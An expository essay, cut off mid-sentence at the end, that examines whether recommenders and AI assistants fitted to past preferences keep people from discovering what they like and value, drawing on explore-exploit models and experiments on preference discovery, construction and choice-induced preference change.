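# Do preference-exploiting assistants stop people from discovering what they value?

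## The question and the argument behind it

Recommender systems and AI assistants suggest or pick much of what people hear, watch, read and buy, mostly by predicting what a person will like from what that person liked before. For example, a listener might let an assistant choose all her music. Nearly everything she played last year was piano jazz, so the assistant queues more of it every day. She enjoys it, but after two years and thousands of tracks she cannot tell whether she would like string quartets, because the assistant never played any. The question is whether this kind of help leaves her knowing less about what she likes than she would without it, and whether the same could happen with things that matter more than music.

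### Recommenders, assistants and agents

A recommender is a system that ranks or selects items for a person, who then chooses among them. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosophical study of how such systems affect authenticity, describes the usual steps on a social media platform. The platform removes items that break its rules. It narrows the rest, possibly millions of items, to about 500 that might interest the user, and scores each one largely by how likely she is to like, comment on, share or linger over it. Then it reorders the list, for instance so that one creator does not fill it. The scores are based mainly on her past behavior and on what people with similar histories did with similar items.

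"Assistant" here covers recommenders, chatbots that give advice, and AI agents, which choose and act for the person. In an example from *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025), a recommender proposes a restaurant and an agent books the table. The difference matters for learning, because someone who reads a list of ten restaurants at least finds out that the nine she doesn't choose exist. Her exposure (everything she meets or experiences, whoever selected it) therefore includes more than her final choice.

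Personalization means changing what a system does on the basis of information about its users. *It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025) describes several ways AI assistants can do this, which include adding earlier messages to the user's prompt without showing her, storing facts about her for later conversations, and compiling a profile from her behavior. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) expresses personalization as a formula. An ordinary language model gives each possible next word a probability that depends on the words so far, p(w_t | w_<t). A personalized one uses p(w_t | w_<t, U_i), where U_i stands for the particular user. If U_i contains only what she listened to last year, the output will fit the tastes she had then.

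### Exploration and exploitation

Exploration is trying options to learn about them, and exploitation is taking the option that looks best so far. "Exploitation" is a neutral term here, as in the LessWrong forum post *An exploration of exploitation bias*, where it means going with something one already knows to be good.

Suppose a diner has ten nights left in a town with two restaurants. She knows one of them and rates it 70 out of 100. The other is new to her and could rate anything from 0 to 100 with equal probability. Its expected rating is 50, so she loses 20 points on average by trying it tonight. But there is a 30% chance that it beats 70, in which case its average rating is 85 and she can keep going back. Once she knows both places, she can expect 74.5 points a night from the better one (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 85). Ten nights at the familiar restaurant give her 700 points, while one night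 at the new one and nine at the better of the two give her an expected 50 + 9 × 74.5 = 720.5. With only two nights left, she should stay with the familiar restaurant, because she would get 140 points there and expect only 124.5 if she tried the new one first. Trying the new restaurant is the better choice when she has six or more nights left.

The physicist Richard Feynman worked out a version of this problem with a whole town of unknown restaurants. *Resolving Feynman's restaurant problem reveals optimal solutions and human strategies* (Christian, Russek and Griffiths, 2026) deciphers his notes. If restaurants are rated from 0 to 1 and n nights are left, the best policy is to keep trying new places until one scores above √n / (√n + 1), and then to eat there every night. The threshold is 0.76 with ten nights left and 0.5 on the last night. An assistant whose makers judge it only by tonight's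 dinner has no such threshold, and it sends the diner to the familiar restaurant however long she is staying.

In Feynman's problem, one visit is enough to learn how good a restaurant is. A bandit problem is harder because the same option can give a different payoff each time, and people learn only about the option they choose. Researchers score strategies by regret, the total payoff lost by not choosing the best option every time. If the diner would have rated the new restaurant 90, ten nights at the old one add up to 200 points of regret, but she doesn't know this because she never tried the new one.

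A preference-exploiting assistant is a system that picks or suggests what it predicts a person will like, based on its record of them, with little or no exploration. Salon's *AI is turning you basic* describes a small example that its researchers made with ChatGPT. They told ChatGPT that an ice-cream customer had chosen Nutty Coconut 70% of the time and split the rest evenly among three other flavors, then asked for the customer's next 100 choices. It picked Nutty Coconut all 100 times. That is the best guess for any single visit, but over 100 visits the customer would have chosen something else about 30 times.

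### Tastes and values

A taste is how much a person enjoys or wants a kind of thing, such as a musical style. A value is something she considers important in life and would stand by on reflection. A preference is a ranking of one option over another, and it can rest on a taste or a value. Brown explains the difference using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between the desires people simply have and those they endorse on reflection. One of Brown's examples is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to go to work every day, but she does not endorse that want and would stand by painting instead. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) has a similar contrast between fleeting wants and durable values.

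Behavioral records don't separate what a user values from other causes of his behavior. Brown imagines a user who stops at a video for twelve seconds. He may enjoy such videos, he may think they are a waste of time but have stopped because this one was garish, or his spouse may have been talking to him. The log is the same in each case. Kirk and colleagues therefore don't claim that a model fitted to a user's behavior gives results the user would endorse on reflection.

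Preferences also differ in whether they existed before anyone asked about them. Preference discovery is learning through experience that one already had a preference, as when the jazz listener hears a quartet and finds that she likes it. A constructed preference is one that a person forms while choosing or answering a question. For example, Brown's lawyer may have had no wish to paint until a colleague asked whether she had always seen herself in law.

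### Three listeners

Studies of recommenders and agents usually measure at least one of three properties of people's choices. Breadth is how varied one person's choices are. Distinctiveness is how far her choices differ from what is popular, which Matz and colleagues score by the inverse popularity of what she picks. Homogenization is different people's choices becoming more alike. In *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024) separate breadth from homogenization by placing every item on a scale of genres. A user's breadth is the spread of her items around her own average, and the spread of users' averages shows how much they differ from one another.

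These can move in opposite directions. Imagine three listeners who start using the same recommender:

| Listener | Genres before | Genres after |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | jazz, blues, soul | jazz, pop, dance, hip-hop |
| Ben | metal, punk, grunge | metal, pop, dance, hip-hop |
| Chitra | folk, country, bluegrass | folk, pop, dance, hip-hop |

Each of them now plays four genres instead of three, so everyone's breadth has increased. Any two of them used to share no genres and now share three. The group's total has dropped from nine genres to six, and if the new genres are the popular ones, everyone's distinctiveness has fallen too. Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) described this pattern early on in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, where they showed that a recommender can lead each customer to new products that are the same for everyone.

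Homogenization is irrelevant to the question of self-knowledge. Ana may have learned a good deal about herself from three unfamiliar genres, even if Ben was learning about the same three. Breadth is more relevant, but a longer list of genres still does not show that Ana learned anything about herself.

### The argument in five premises

The case against preference-exploiting assistants is easier to test in pieces:

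1. People learn what they value partly by trying things.
2. Assistants fitted to known preferences offer fewer chances to try.
3. People do not make up the loss elsewhere.
4. Less trying leaves them knowing themselves less well.
5. What holds for tastes holds for values.

If the first four claims are read as claims about tastes, they are meant to establish the conclusion for music, food and films. The fifth extends the conclusion to what people consider important.

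Songs, films and meals are what economists call experience goods. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019) point out in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* that a user learns what such a good is worth to her only by consuming it. The first premise includes the word "partly" because people can also learn from reviews, friends' advice and their own thinking. Experimenters can test the premise by asking people how much they will enjoy something unfamiliar, letting them try it, and checking whether their later forecasts or choices improve. They then have to work out whether people discovered a liking they already had or acquired it through repetition.

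On the second premise, Matz and colleagues expected personalization to reduce breadth, because an agent fitted to one person keeps choosing the most likely option within that person's usual range. A study testing this needs to compare people who use a recommender with similar people who don't, because someone whose listening narrows over a year with a recommender might have narrowed it anyway. The study should also record both what people were offered and what they chose.

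Data from a single platform cannot settle the third premise, because they leave out what people hear elsewhere. Our jazz listener may also have a car radio and a sister who sings in a choir. Diaries could settle it, as could tracking everything a person listens to, preferably with the assistant switched on for some people at random. The result is hard to predict, because she might spend the time she saves on going to concerts, or she might let the assistant choose the concerts as well.

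The fourth premise does not follow from the first. Losing trials leaves her knowing less only if they would have taught her something she doesn't learn another way. One more piano trio teaches her very little. Trying new things is not enough either. *Beyond Serendipity* (2026), a study of music recommendation, starts from the observation that exposure to unfamiliar items does not ensure that people understand or appreciate them. A few well-chosen trials might teach her more than many careless ones.

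Recommendations can even prompt self-knowledge directly. Brown cites the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realized that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. In Brown's account, her feed raised a question that only she could answer. He cautions that users rarely know why an item appeared, and that the reason may be only the neighborhood they live in. To test the fourth premise, researchers would have to measure how well people predict their own reactions to unfamiliar things, and how sure they are of those predictions. Play histories don't contain this information. Aridor and colleagues call for roughly this kind of data, on what users believe about items and how those beliefs change.

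The fifth premise matters most, but so far it rests more on argument than on measurement. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, favors personalization but warns that a system that satisfies present preferences too well may remove the friction that leads people to revise them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, worry that anchoring people to their current values may keep them from the transformative experiences through which values often change. They think assistants pose a different kind of risk from recommenders, because assistants also produce and frame the information a person reasons with. Neither paper followed real people's values over time. The first is a position paper, and the second builds mathematical models and simulations.

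What holds for songs may not carry over to values, because a song takes three minutes and can be skipped, whereas nobody can sample parenthood or a legal career that way. People may also settle their values through argument or commitment, without trying anything out. Useful evidence would come from tracking what people endorse on reflection, over years if possible, or at least before and after they take an assistant's advice on a personal or moral matter.

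### The rival hypothesis

The opposite view is that people explore too little when left alone, and that an assistant can widen what they try. The psychology paper *On the decision to explore new alternatives* supports the first claim, as it points to a tendency to under-explore new options in various domains.

In a model by Aridor and colleagues, trying one item changes what a user expects of similar items more than what she expects of distant ones, and makes her surer about the similar ones. If she dislikes uncertainty, she values an untried item at μ − ½γσ², where μ is the enjoyment she expects, σ² is her uncertainty about it, and γ is how much uncertainty bothers her. In their worked example, the first item turns out 0.5 better than expected. A neighboring item then has μ = 0.25 and σ² = 0.75, while a distant one has μ = 0.125 and σ² of about 0.94, so she expects to enjoy the neighbor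 more and is less uncertain about it. If the first item is instead 0.5 worse than expected, the same formula gives −1.00 for the neighbor and −1.06 for the distant item when γ = 2. She keeps choosing items close to one she disliked because she has a better idea of what she will get. This narrowing happens without an assistant, and an assistant that told her something about the distant items could lead her to choose more widely.

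Others have similar hopes. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) imagine a robot that shows its owner ways of arranging a desk that she would never have tried. Their paper, *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, presents a formal model of helping someone who is still learning what she wants. *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)* (2024) describes a proposal for recommenders meant to help users develop and understand their own tastes. The Salon researchers, though alarmed, also think that AI could find things just beyond a person's usual range if its makers rewarded it for doing so.

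Much of the disagreement is about what people would do without the assistant. In the five-premise argument they would explore, while in the rival hypothesis they would replay the same albums. To choose between the two, researchers need to know what people try unaided and whether they learn anything from what an assistant adds. The answer may differ from person to person. An assistant that plays only piano jazz could keep a curious listener from discovering a great deal about her tastes, but make almost no difference to a timid one who would have played piano jazz anyway.

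## How people learn their tastes by trying things

People can sometimes predict what they will enjoy without trying it. Kahneman and Snell reported in 1990 that people do this fairly well for familiar and immediate experiences, but Loewenstein and Adler found in 1995 that people fail to foresee changes in their own tastes. In *Preference Discovery* (2019), Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig cite both results and ask how much people would learn about their tastes if they could learn only by trying things. One of the three avoided celeriac until a few years earlier because she expected to dislike it. She liked it when she tried it, and she is probably still avoiding other vegetables she would like for the same reason.

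### An experiment with ten made-up fruits

Delaney and colleagues had 646 people play an online shopping game lasting 10 or 20 rounds. Players could buy three items per round, or six if they were in the higher-income group. Bread was always available and always worth 65 points. The game also had ten fictional fruits, each worth between 50 and 80 points. Half of the fruits had a 50% chance of being available in any round, and the other half had a 25% chance. The fruits' values differed between players but stayed the same throughout a game. Players received a dollar for every 1,000 points.

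Players first saw a guess of each fruit's value, which was the true value plus a random error of up to 25 points in either direction, or up to 49 points for some players. Buying one unit of a fruit replaced the guess with the true value.

Suppose a player can buy three items and sees bread, worth 65 points a loaf, and a fruit with a guessed value of 60. If the guess is right, one fruit and two loaves will give her 190 points, 5 fewer than three loaves would. If the fruit turns out to be worth 75, she can buy three whenever it is on sale again and earn 30 points more than she would from bread. If it is worth 52, she has lost 13 points and doesn't have to buy it again.

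The experimenters assigned the values in this game instead of having players taste real food. This let them see exactly what each player had yet to discover, which they could not have done with real food. But the design assumes that people have fixed preferences and discover them only by trying things. The experiment can therefore show how far people get in discovering fixed preferences, but not whether preferences are fixed in the first place.

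Players tried new fruits quickly at first and then slowed down. In the 20-round games, they learned about one new value per round in rounds 2 to 6, but only 0.08 per round in rounds 15 to 18. Three quarters tried nothing new in the last five rounds. By the end, players had tried about 87% of the fruits on average, and half had tried all of them, compared with only 16% in the 10-round games.

The fruits that players never tried tended to be rarely on sale, to have low starting guesses, or to appear beside more attractive items. Players with higher incomes were more likely to try everything, with 36% of those who could buy six items doing so, compared with 27% of those who could buy three. Larger errors in the guesses made players more willing to try a fruit with a low guess, which might be much better than it looked, and less willing to try one with a high guess.

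Slowing down near the end is sensible, just as a diner with two nights left in town should stay with the restaurant she knows. So the slowdown alone doesn't show that players would have left some fruits untried forever. Delaney and colleagues therefore counted the players who had tried every fruit that looked better than bread but not every fruit that really was better. These players had no reason to try anything else unless they were willing to gamble on a fruit that looked worse than bread. They made up 33% of players at the end of the 20-round games. The figure falls to 12% if players are assumed to take any gamble that might be worthwhile, but their behavior was closer to the assumption that they wouldn't gamble on fruits that looked worse than bread.

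Delaney and colleagues measured the resulting loss by dividing the points a player earned in a round by the most she could have earned if she had known every value. Players averaged 90.7% in the last round of the 10-round games and 95.4% in the last round of the 20-round games, so the loss shrank but did not reach zero. The percentages look high partly because bread is worth so much. Given the game's values and frequencies, a player who bought only bread would average roughly 89%.

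Some of the remaining loss did not come from undiscovered preferences. Players who failed to choose within a minute earned no points, and about 6% of all rounds ended with no points. In 21% of choices, players bought an item they knew was worth less than another on sale, though usually by fewer than ten points. There is clearer evidence that players lacked knowledge in the fact that 42% of them had still not tried every fruit better than bread after 20 rounds.

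### Why untried things look worse than they are

Suppose two fruits are each worth 70 points. A player guesses 85 for the first and 55 for the second, so her errors are +15 and −15 and her average error is zero. She buys the first fruit because it looks better than bread, and learns that it is worth 70, but she doesn't buy the second because it looks worse than bread. Her average error is now −7.5, because she still undervalues the second fruit by 15. Whenever only that fruit and bread are on sale, she buys bread and gets 5 points less than the fruit would have given her.

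The same thing happened in the experiment. In the first round the average error was −0.16, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the last round it was −2.9 in the 10-round games and −2.0 in the 20-round games. These averages are small because players had tried most items by then and knew their values exactly. Among items still untried after 20 rounds, the average error was −15.3.

No player became more pessimistic about any particular fruit, since a guess changed only when she tried the fruit. But players were more likely to test and correct a guess that was too high than one that was too low, so the remaining guesses were on average far too low. The same selection should affect anyone who tries only what looks good. If an assistant asks such a person which unfamiliar things she might like, her answers will tend to be too negative.

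One purchase is enough to judge a fruit in the fruit game, but one bad concert may be little evidence about a style of music. Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *The road not taken*, studied wrong first impressions in a bandit problem where each choice gave only partial information. About 300 people in each of two experiments drew colored balls from two bags with identical contents. The first 16 draws took 12 balls from one bag and 4 from the other, which led people to associate the bag they had seen more often with the more common color. They then made 84 draws of their own.

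In the first experiment, one color won points and the other did nothing, and the false belief faded. In the second, one color lost points from a sum that people thought they had earned. The belief faded again when losses were frequent but lasted when they were rare. On average, people in the rare-loss group still thought the more common color was 7 percentage points more likely to come from one bag than from the other. When wins were frequent, the gap was 4 points, which was not significantly different from zero.

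The difference between 4 and 7 points is small, so the contrast between gains and losses needs more testing. The results still suggest that people who keep sampling can overcome a wrong first impression. This may be harder when their usual choice nearly always prevents something unpleasant, because they then have little reason to check whether the alternative would too.

### Stable choices that are not true preferences

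In the theory that Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025) present in *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, people's choices eventually settle down, but not necessarily on what they would like best. A person who stops trying new things also stops learning, so her choices look consistent whether or not they suit her. Steady behavior therefore doesn't show a recommender's makers that a user knows what she likes.

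In a 2018 draft of *Preference Discovery*, the same authors derive this from the cost of trying. Their imaginary consumer, Alice, never forgets what she has learned and always weighs the future correctly. She learns her taste for an item as soon as she has had a "nibble" of it, meaning the smallest amount that tells her anything. She will try an unattractive-looking item i if

U − U_i < δφ

where U is the most enjoyment she can expect today, U_i is the most she can expect today if she spends some of her money on a nibble of i, φ is the future enjoyment she can expect to gain from knowing her taste for it, and δ is the weight she gives to the future. In the fruit example above, U is 195 and U_i is 190, so she should try the fruit if the information is worth more than 5 points to her.

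Alice can't learn what apples taste like from an atom of apple. If she could, she would give up almost nothing by trying each item, and she would try everything. Because a real trial requires her to give something up and its benefit is limited, she leaves some items untried however long she lives, and some of those may be things she would have loved. She is more likely to miss an item if she is impatient, risk-averse or poor, or if the item is rare or expensive.

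The order in which people try things also affects what they learn about their tastes. Suppose Alice expects little of rhubarb and slightly more of kumquats, which she would in fact love. If she comes across rhubarb before she has tried kumquats, she may taste it, because she gives up little by doing so. If she has already discovered that she loves kumquats, rhubarb may no longer seem worth eating instead, and she may never learn whether she likes it.

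Alice remains ignorant even though she explores as much as she should, because trying everything would be irrational given the costs. Real people can explore too little or too much, as Ashby and Teodorescu (2019) found with 131 online participants in *The effect of switching costs on choice-inertia and its consequences*. Each participant made 50 choices between two options whose average payoffs they had to learn, then did the same with other pairs. Depending on their group, they paid 0, 10 or 20 points for each switch between options. The 10- and 20-point charges were high, since the options paid between 13 and 25 points on average.

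Ashby and Teodorescu looked at the people who were no longer switching near the end of each set. When switching was free, all of them had settled on the better option, compared with 81% when it cost 10 points and 78% when it cost 20. Among all participants, however, only 58% chose the better option every time in this period when switching was free, compared with 74% and 77% with the two costs. So the cost left some people stuck with the worse option after too little exploration and stopped others from going back to it.

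### Fifty rounds of music

*Learning by consuming in the lab* (Lévy-Garboua, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people listened to music over 50 rounds. In each round, a participant picked one of four styles, heard a randomly drawn one-minute sample of it, and rated the experience on a ten-point scale. Sixty-eight people chose between familiar styles (pop/rock, classical, rap/R&B and jazz/blues). The other 72 chose between traditional music from Africa, America, Europe and Asia, which most of them had probably never heard. The samples were free, so participants who tried a style gave up only the chance to hear another one for that minute.

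To measure how concentrated each person's choices were, the researchers squared the share of rounds she spent on each style and added up the squares. The result is 0.25 if she divides her rounds equally among the four styles and 1 if she sticks to one. The table gives the averages.

| Rounds | Concentration, familiar | Rating, familiar | Concentration, unfamiliar | Rating, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
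| 1–12 | 0.42 | 5.66 | 0.29 | 5.07 |
| 13–25 | 0.54 | 5.82 | 0.37 | 4.96 |
| 26–50 | 0.52 | 5.47 | 0.37 | 4.72 |

In both groups, people explored for about 12 rounds, then concentrated more on certain styles and changed little after that. Picking styles at random for 12 rounds would give an average concentration of 0.31. The unfamiliar group's concentration was slightly lower, at 0.29, which suggests that many people were rotating through the styles early on.

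Ratings fell in the second half even though people were by then choosing more of what they liked. Lévy-Garboua and colleagues attribute this to satiation, meaning that people enjoy a style less the more they hear it. They model a person's enjoyment as her taste for the sample plus α/(1 + n), where n is how many times she has heard the style, and they estimate α at 1.84 for the familiar group. The second term adds 0.92 points to the first sample of a style but only 0.17 to the tenth. In the short run, then, someone who knows her favorite style may still switch because she is tired of it.

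They also model what she learns. After each sample, her prediction for the style moves part of the way toward the taste the sample revealed. Midway through the early rounds, it moved about 14% of the way for African and Asian music, the least familiar styles, and about 8% for pop/rock. If she expected 5 points and her taste for the sample was 8, her prediction would rise to 5.42 for African or Asian music and 5.24 for pop/rock. As she hears more of a style, each new sample changes her prediction less.

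People learned a good deal by this measure. The average gap between what they expected from a style and their estimated lasting taste for it fell from 1.88 to 0.50 points for pop/rock, and from 2.28 to 0.43 for African music. Classical and jazz, which the familiar group had ranked lowest, turned out better than expected and ended up close to pop/rock. This fits the fruit game, where people underrated what they hadn't tried.

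However, the gain in self-knowledge is an estimate, unlike the choices and ratings, which the researchers observed directly. They inferred how much participants initially expected to enjoy each style from how often they had listened to it before the experiment, rather than asking them, and calculated their final expectations with the learning model. A person may rarely play jazz because she has no one to listen with, but this method would record her as expecting to dislike it.

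People often chose a style other than the one the model identified as their best option, an estimated 44.7% of the time with familiar styles and 61.5% with unfamiliar ones. Picking at random would give 75%. This suggests that people left alone do more than replay their favorites, at least when trying something else is free and takes a minute. With unfamiliar styles, people who scored highest on openness, a personality trait, had an estimated exploration rate five times that of people who scored lowest. With familiar styles, the rate was 3.4 times as high.

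People who explored more gave higher average ratings only when the musical styles were familiar. Lévy-Garboua and colleagues compared people whose choices in the first 12 rounds were more varied than average (high explorers) with people whose choices were less varied (low explorers). With familiar styles, high explorers gave an average rating of 5.68 over the whole experiment and low explorers 5.43. The high explorers had listened to more classical and jazz, which they came to appreciate, and the variety meant they tired of the music more slowly. With unfamiliar styles, both groups averaged 4.87. High explorers spent more time on styles they liked less, especially Asian music, while low explorers grew tired of their favorites.

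The comparison has limits. People chose how much to explore, so the high explorers in the familiar group may simply have been people who enjoy more kinds of music. Fifty minutes is also a short time for a discovery to make up for the disliked samples heard along the way, and someone who found a style she loved could enjoy it for decades. The ratings also measure enjoyment, which can fall while self-knowledge grows. A listener who hears several samples of Asian music and dislikes them all enjoys the session less than one who stays with African music, but she learns something about her taste that the other listener doesn't.

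### What follows for the first premise

The music experiment supports the premise for tastes, because listening seems to have brought people's expectations closer to what they enjoyed. But neither experiment recorded people's own forecasts, and Klein, Walsh and Zhang (2025) point out in *Do I Really Want to Buy This?* that there is little evidence from outside the laboratory. They use the browsing records of smartphone shoppers to study how much they learn about their preferences while they search. If shoppers do learn this way, they learn before they own the phone, so not all discovery requires consumption.

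The experiments also show that people don't fully know their own tastes even without an assistant. They miss things they would like, sometimes for good reasons, and tend to underestimate how much they would like them.

Under this theory, an assistant could leave people knowing even less about their own tastes without hiding anything from them. Alice is less likely to try an item when the alternatives look more attractive, and if an assistant always has a good piano trio ready, she gives up more by trying a string quartet. But she is also less likely to try things she rarely comes across, so an assistant can make her more likely to try quartets by suggesting one every week.

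## Whether values are discovered, constructed or acquired

Players of the fruit game had something to discover because the experimenters had fixed the worth of every fruit beforehand. Nobody has fixed the worth of the things that matter most in a life. Suppose the jazz listener's assistant now also helps her plan her evenings and her savings. Its record of her shows no interest in religion or children, so it never suggests religious music or brings up parenthood. She may be missing something she already wants. She may instead have no preference about either until something makes her choose, or have to change as a person before she could care about them.

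### Discovering a preference

The economist Charles Plott set out the discovery view in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). According to Sugden's summary in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024), Plott hypothesized that each person has coherent preferences, though her choices may not reflect them when a task is new to her. He proposed that with enough experience and enough at stake, her choices come to reflect the preferences she had all along.

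If Plott is right, the listener already has a preference about whether to hear a Bach cantata or another piano trio, and about whether to have children. The assistant keeps her from discovering these preferences. She can still discover the musical one later, when she goes to church to hear her sister's choir, because she will still have it. She may also still have her preference about children at fifty, but by then she may be unable to act on it.

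Sugden, Cubitt, Loomes and Starmer tested the hypothesis that practice brings out people's consistent underlying preferences. They gave people repeated, paid experience of risky choices, sometimes in markets, and checked the choices against expected utility theory. In that theory, a consistent person multiplies how good each outcome would be for her by its probability, adds up the results for each option and takes the option with the highest total. People often went on violating the theory despite their experience, which counts against the hypothesis.

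The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected to Plott's reasoning. Plott took consistent choices for granted and used psychology only to explain inconsistent ones. Kahneman compared this with studying accurate vision and optical illusions separately. People overestimate distances in fog because they treat blur as a sign of distance, and the same habit helps them judge distances correctly in clear air. One explanation has to cover both accurate and mistaken judgments, so consistent choices do not prove that a stable preference lies behind them.

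Kahneman still defended a weaker kind of discovery in emails to Sugden in 2015. He thought people often feel that some of their choices express their "true self" better than others. In an informal study, he asked people whether they would replace a lost ticket, and whether they would buy a ticket after losing some cash. Those who considered the lost ticket first often said no, then changed their answer to yes after considering the lost cash. Those who considered the cash first said yes and kept that answer. Kahneman concluded that people saw the answer about cash as truer to themselves.

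This would preserve the idea that people discover their values in cases where a person knows which of her answers she stands by. The listener may want children after a weekend with her nieces and not want them after a bad week at work. If she reliably trusts the weekend answer, she has something to discover. Sugden doubts that people consistently trust the same moods, and Kahneman accepted that some conflicts leave people with no answer.

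### Constructing a preference

Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, quotes an old joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the research on preferences fits the third umpire best.

His main evidence is the preference reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people in a Las Vegas casino two bets, played with chips worth 25 cents each. The safer bet had an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The long shot had a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. The same people later named the lowest price they would accept for each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% asked a higher price for the long shot.

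Slovic's explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward imprecisely, while people who choose focus more on the chances of winning. Consistent with this, reversals in a later study fell from 41% with cash prizes to 24% with prizes that are harder to turn into a price, such as a restaurant dinner or a week of free films. Plott himself had tried to discredit the original finding in 1979, when he and David Grether designed experiments to address thirteen possible flaws in the earlier work, but the reversals persisted.

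Prices can also depend on numbers unrelated to the product. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked business students whether they would buy various goods at a price made from the last two digits of their Social Security numbers. The students then put their own prices on the goods. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* reports that students with numbers in the lowest fifth priced a bottle of Côtes du Rhône at $8.64 on average, and students in the highest fifth priced it at $27.91. The numbers are random, so the two groups should have had much the same taste in wine.

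After the first price, however, people consistently offered more for goods that were clearly better or larger. Ariely and colleagues point out that this creates an illusion of stable preferences. A company that fitted an assistant to these prices would see a sensible pattern but couldn't tell from it that a random number had set the overall price level. Experience with a good didn't reduce the random number's effect.

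The listener, then, may have no preference between life with children and life without them until someone raises the question, and her answer may depend on how they raise it. Her sister might ask who she wants around her at seventy. An assistant that mentions children only as a line in her savings plan draws her attention to the cost, much as asking gamblers to price a bet draws their attention to the payoff. The assistant can prevent her from forming a preference herself, either by never giving her an occasion to consider the question or by framing it so that one answer is almost inevitable, even though she had no earlier preference for it to hide.

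This is a problem for the fourth premise, that people who try fewer things know themselves less well. If an assistant has shaped both a person's choices and the preferences behind them, she may predict her own reactions very accurately, and researchers who tested only those predictions would find nothing wrong.

The main objection to this account is that people already have some preferences before they choose. *The Synthesis of Preference* argues that inherent preferences are everywhere and that research on construction may have gone too far. In addition, Slovic reports that Chu and Chu (1990) and Cox and Grether (1994) eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A defender of construction can reply that penalties teach people to give consistent answers whether or not they had a preference to begin with. In any case, markets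 don't penalize inconsistent views about parenthood, so whatever corrects the way people price bets is unlikely to correct their values.

### Liking what one has chosen

If people construct their preferences, they may do so partly from their own past choices. Someone who notices that she has listened to jazz for two years may conclude that she must love it. If an assistant picked the jazz, it would have helped create the preference it serves.

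In the classic experiment on whether choosing changes preferences, people rate some items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate everything again. People usually rate the chosen item higher the second time. But Chen and Risen showed in 2010 that this can happen without any change in preference, because ratings are imprecise. A person may give two mugs a 6 although she already likes the blue one slightly more, then choose the blue one and later give it a 7.

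Nakamura and Kawabata (2013), in *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, avoided the problem by giving participants no real choice. Twenty adults rated 240 computer-generated faces. They then thought they were choosing the face they preferred from two flashed for 10 milliseconds, but the flash showed two copies of an unrelated face. Afterward, the experimenters displayed two faces that the participant had rated equally and marked one as the participant's choice. Participants later rated the "chosen" faces higher than before, while their ratings of the others did not change significantly.

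The effect did not appear when participants had to pick the face they liked less, or the rounder one. It seems they had to believe they were choosing what they liked. Nakamura and Kawabata also cite a study by Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) that found no effect when people thought a computer had made the choice. If this carries over to daily life, a recommender that leaves the final click to the listener could change her preferences more than an agent that chooses for her. These were small experiments with deceptive instructions, though, and none involved an assistant.

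Hornsby and Love (2020), in *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, offer a model of how past choices could shape preferences. Every option has a score on several attributes, such as how fast or how sad a piece of music is. The chooser has an ideal point on the same scales, and an option appeals to her less the farther it is from that point:

a_i = −γ √( Σ_j w_j (o_ij − p_j)² )

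Here o_ij is option i's score on attribute j, p_j is her ideal score, w_j is her attention to the attribute, and γ sets how much distance matters. Her probability of choosing option i is exp(a_i) divided by the sum of exp(a_k) over all options. After each choice, p and w shift slightly in a direction that makes the same choice more likely next time.

Suppose her ideal point is (0.5, 0.5), both attention weights are 0.5, and she must choose between options at (0.2, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.2). Both are equally far from her ideal point, so she has a 50% chance of choosing either. If she takes the first, and γ is 1 and the learning rate is 0.01, her ideal point moves to (0.5, 0.505). Only the second number changes, because the options are identical on the first attribute. Hornsby and Love simulated 10,000 choices between options scattered around these two positions. Neither type was better at the start,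 and the early choices were close to random, but the simulated chooser came to favor one type and then chose it more and more.

They tested the idea on people in two experiments. In the first, 966 people designed a toy robot by choosing some of its features. They then met a second robot with all the features they had rejected, and both robots turned around to reveal random patterns on their backs. People liked the pattern unique to their own robot slightly more than a pattern that both robots shared, and they clearly liked the pattern unique to the other robot least. Choice may not fully explain this result, because the second robot frowned and the instructions said that it disliked the participant's design.

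Hornsby and Love's second experiment, which is closer to values, had 953 Americans vote for one of two fictional politicians on trivial grounds, such as whether he liked cats or dogs. The politicians then revealed opposite, randomly assigned positions on abortion, immigration or trade. Voters marked their own views on a slider, which the researchers converted to a scale from 1 to 100, with higher numbers for right-wing views. The median was 56 when the chosen politician turned out to be right-wing and 39 when he was left-wing. The medians were 82 and 49.5 among people who leaned Republican, and 40 and 31.5 among those who leaned Democratic, where the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

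The experiment doesn't show that a vote about cats changed anyone's values, such as their view of abortion, for longer than a few minutes. Each person answered only once, moments after voting. They were asked how much they agreed with "your candidate", so some may have been expressing loyalty to the candidate they had picked.

Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, ran a larger test of choice alone, with real money. One of their bets offered a 32% chance of £4.70 and £1.50 otherwise. Some participants first saw it next to a plainly worse bet, such as one with the same prizes but only a 27% chance of the larger one, and chose it. Others saw it next to a plainly better bet and rejected it. Neither group could learn anything about their own tastes from these choices. Everyone then chose between the original bet and a new one that was neither plainly better nor plainly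 worse, with a 38% chance of £3.70 and £1.70 otherwise.

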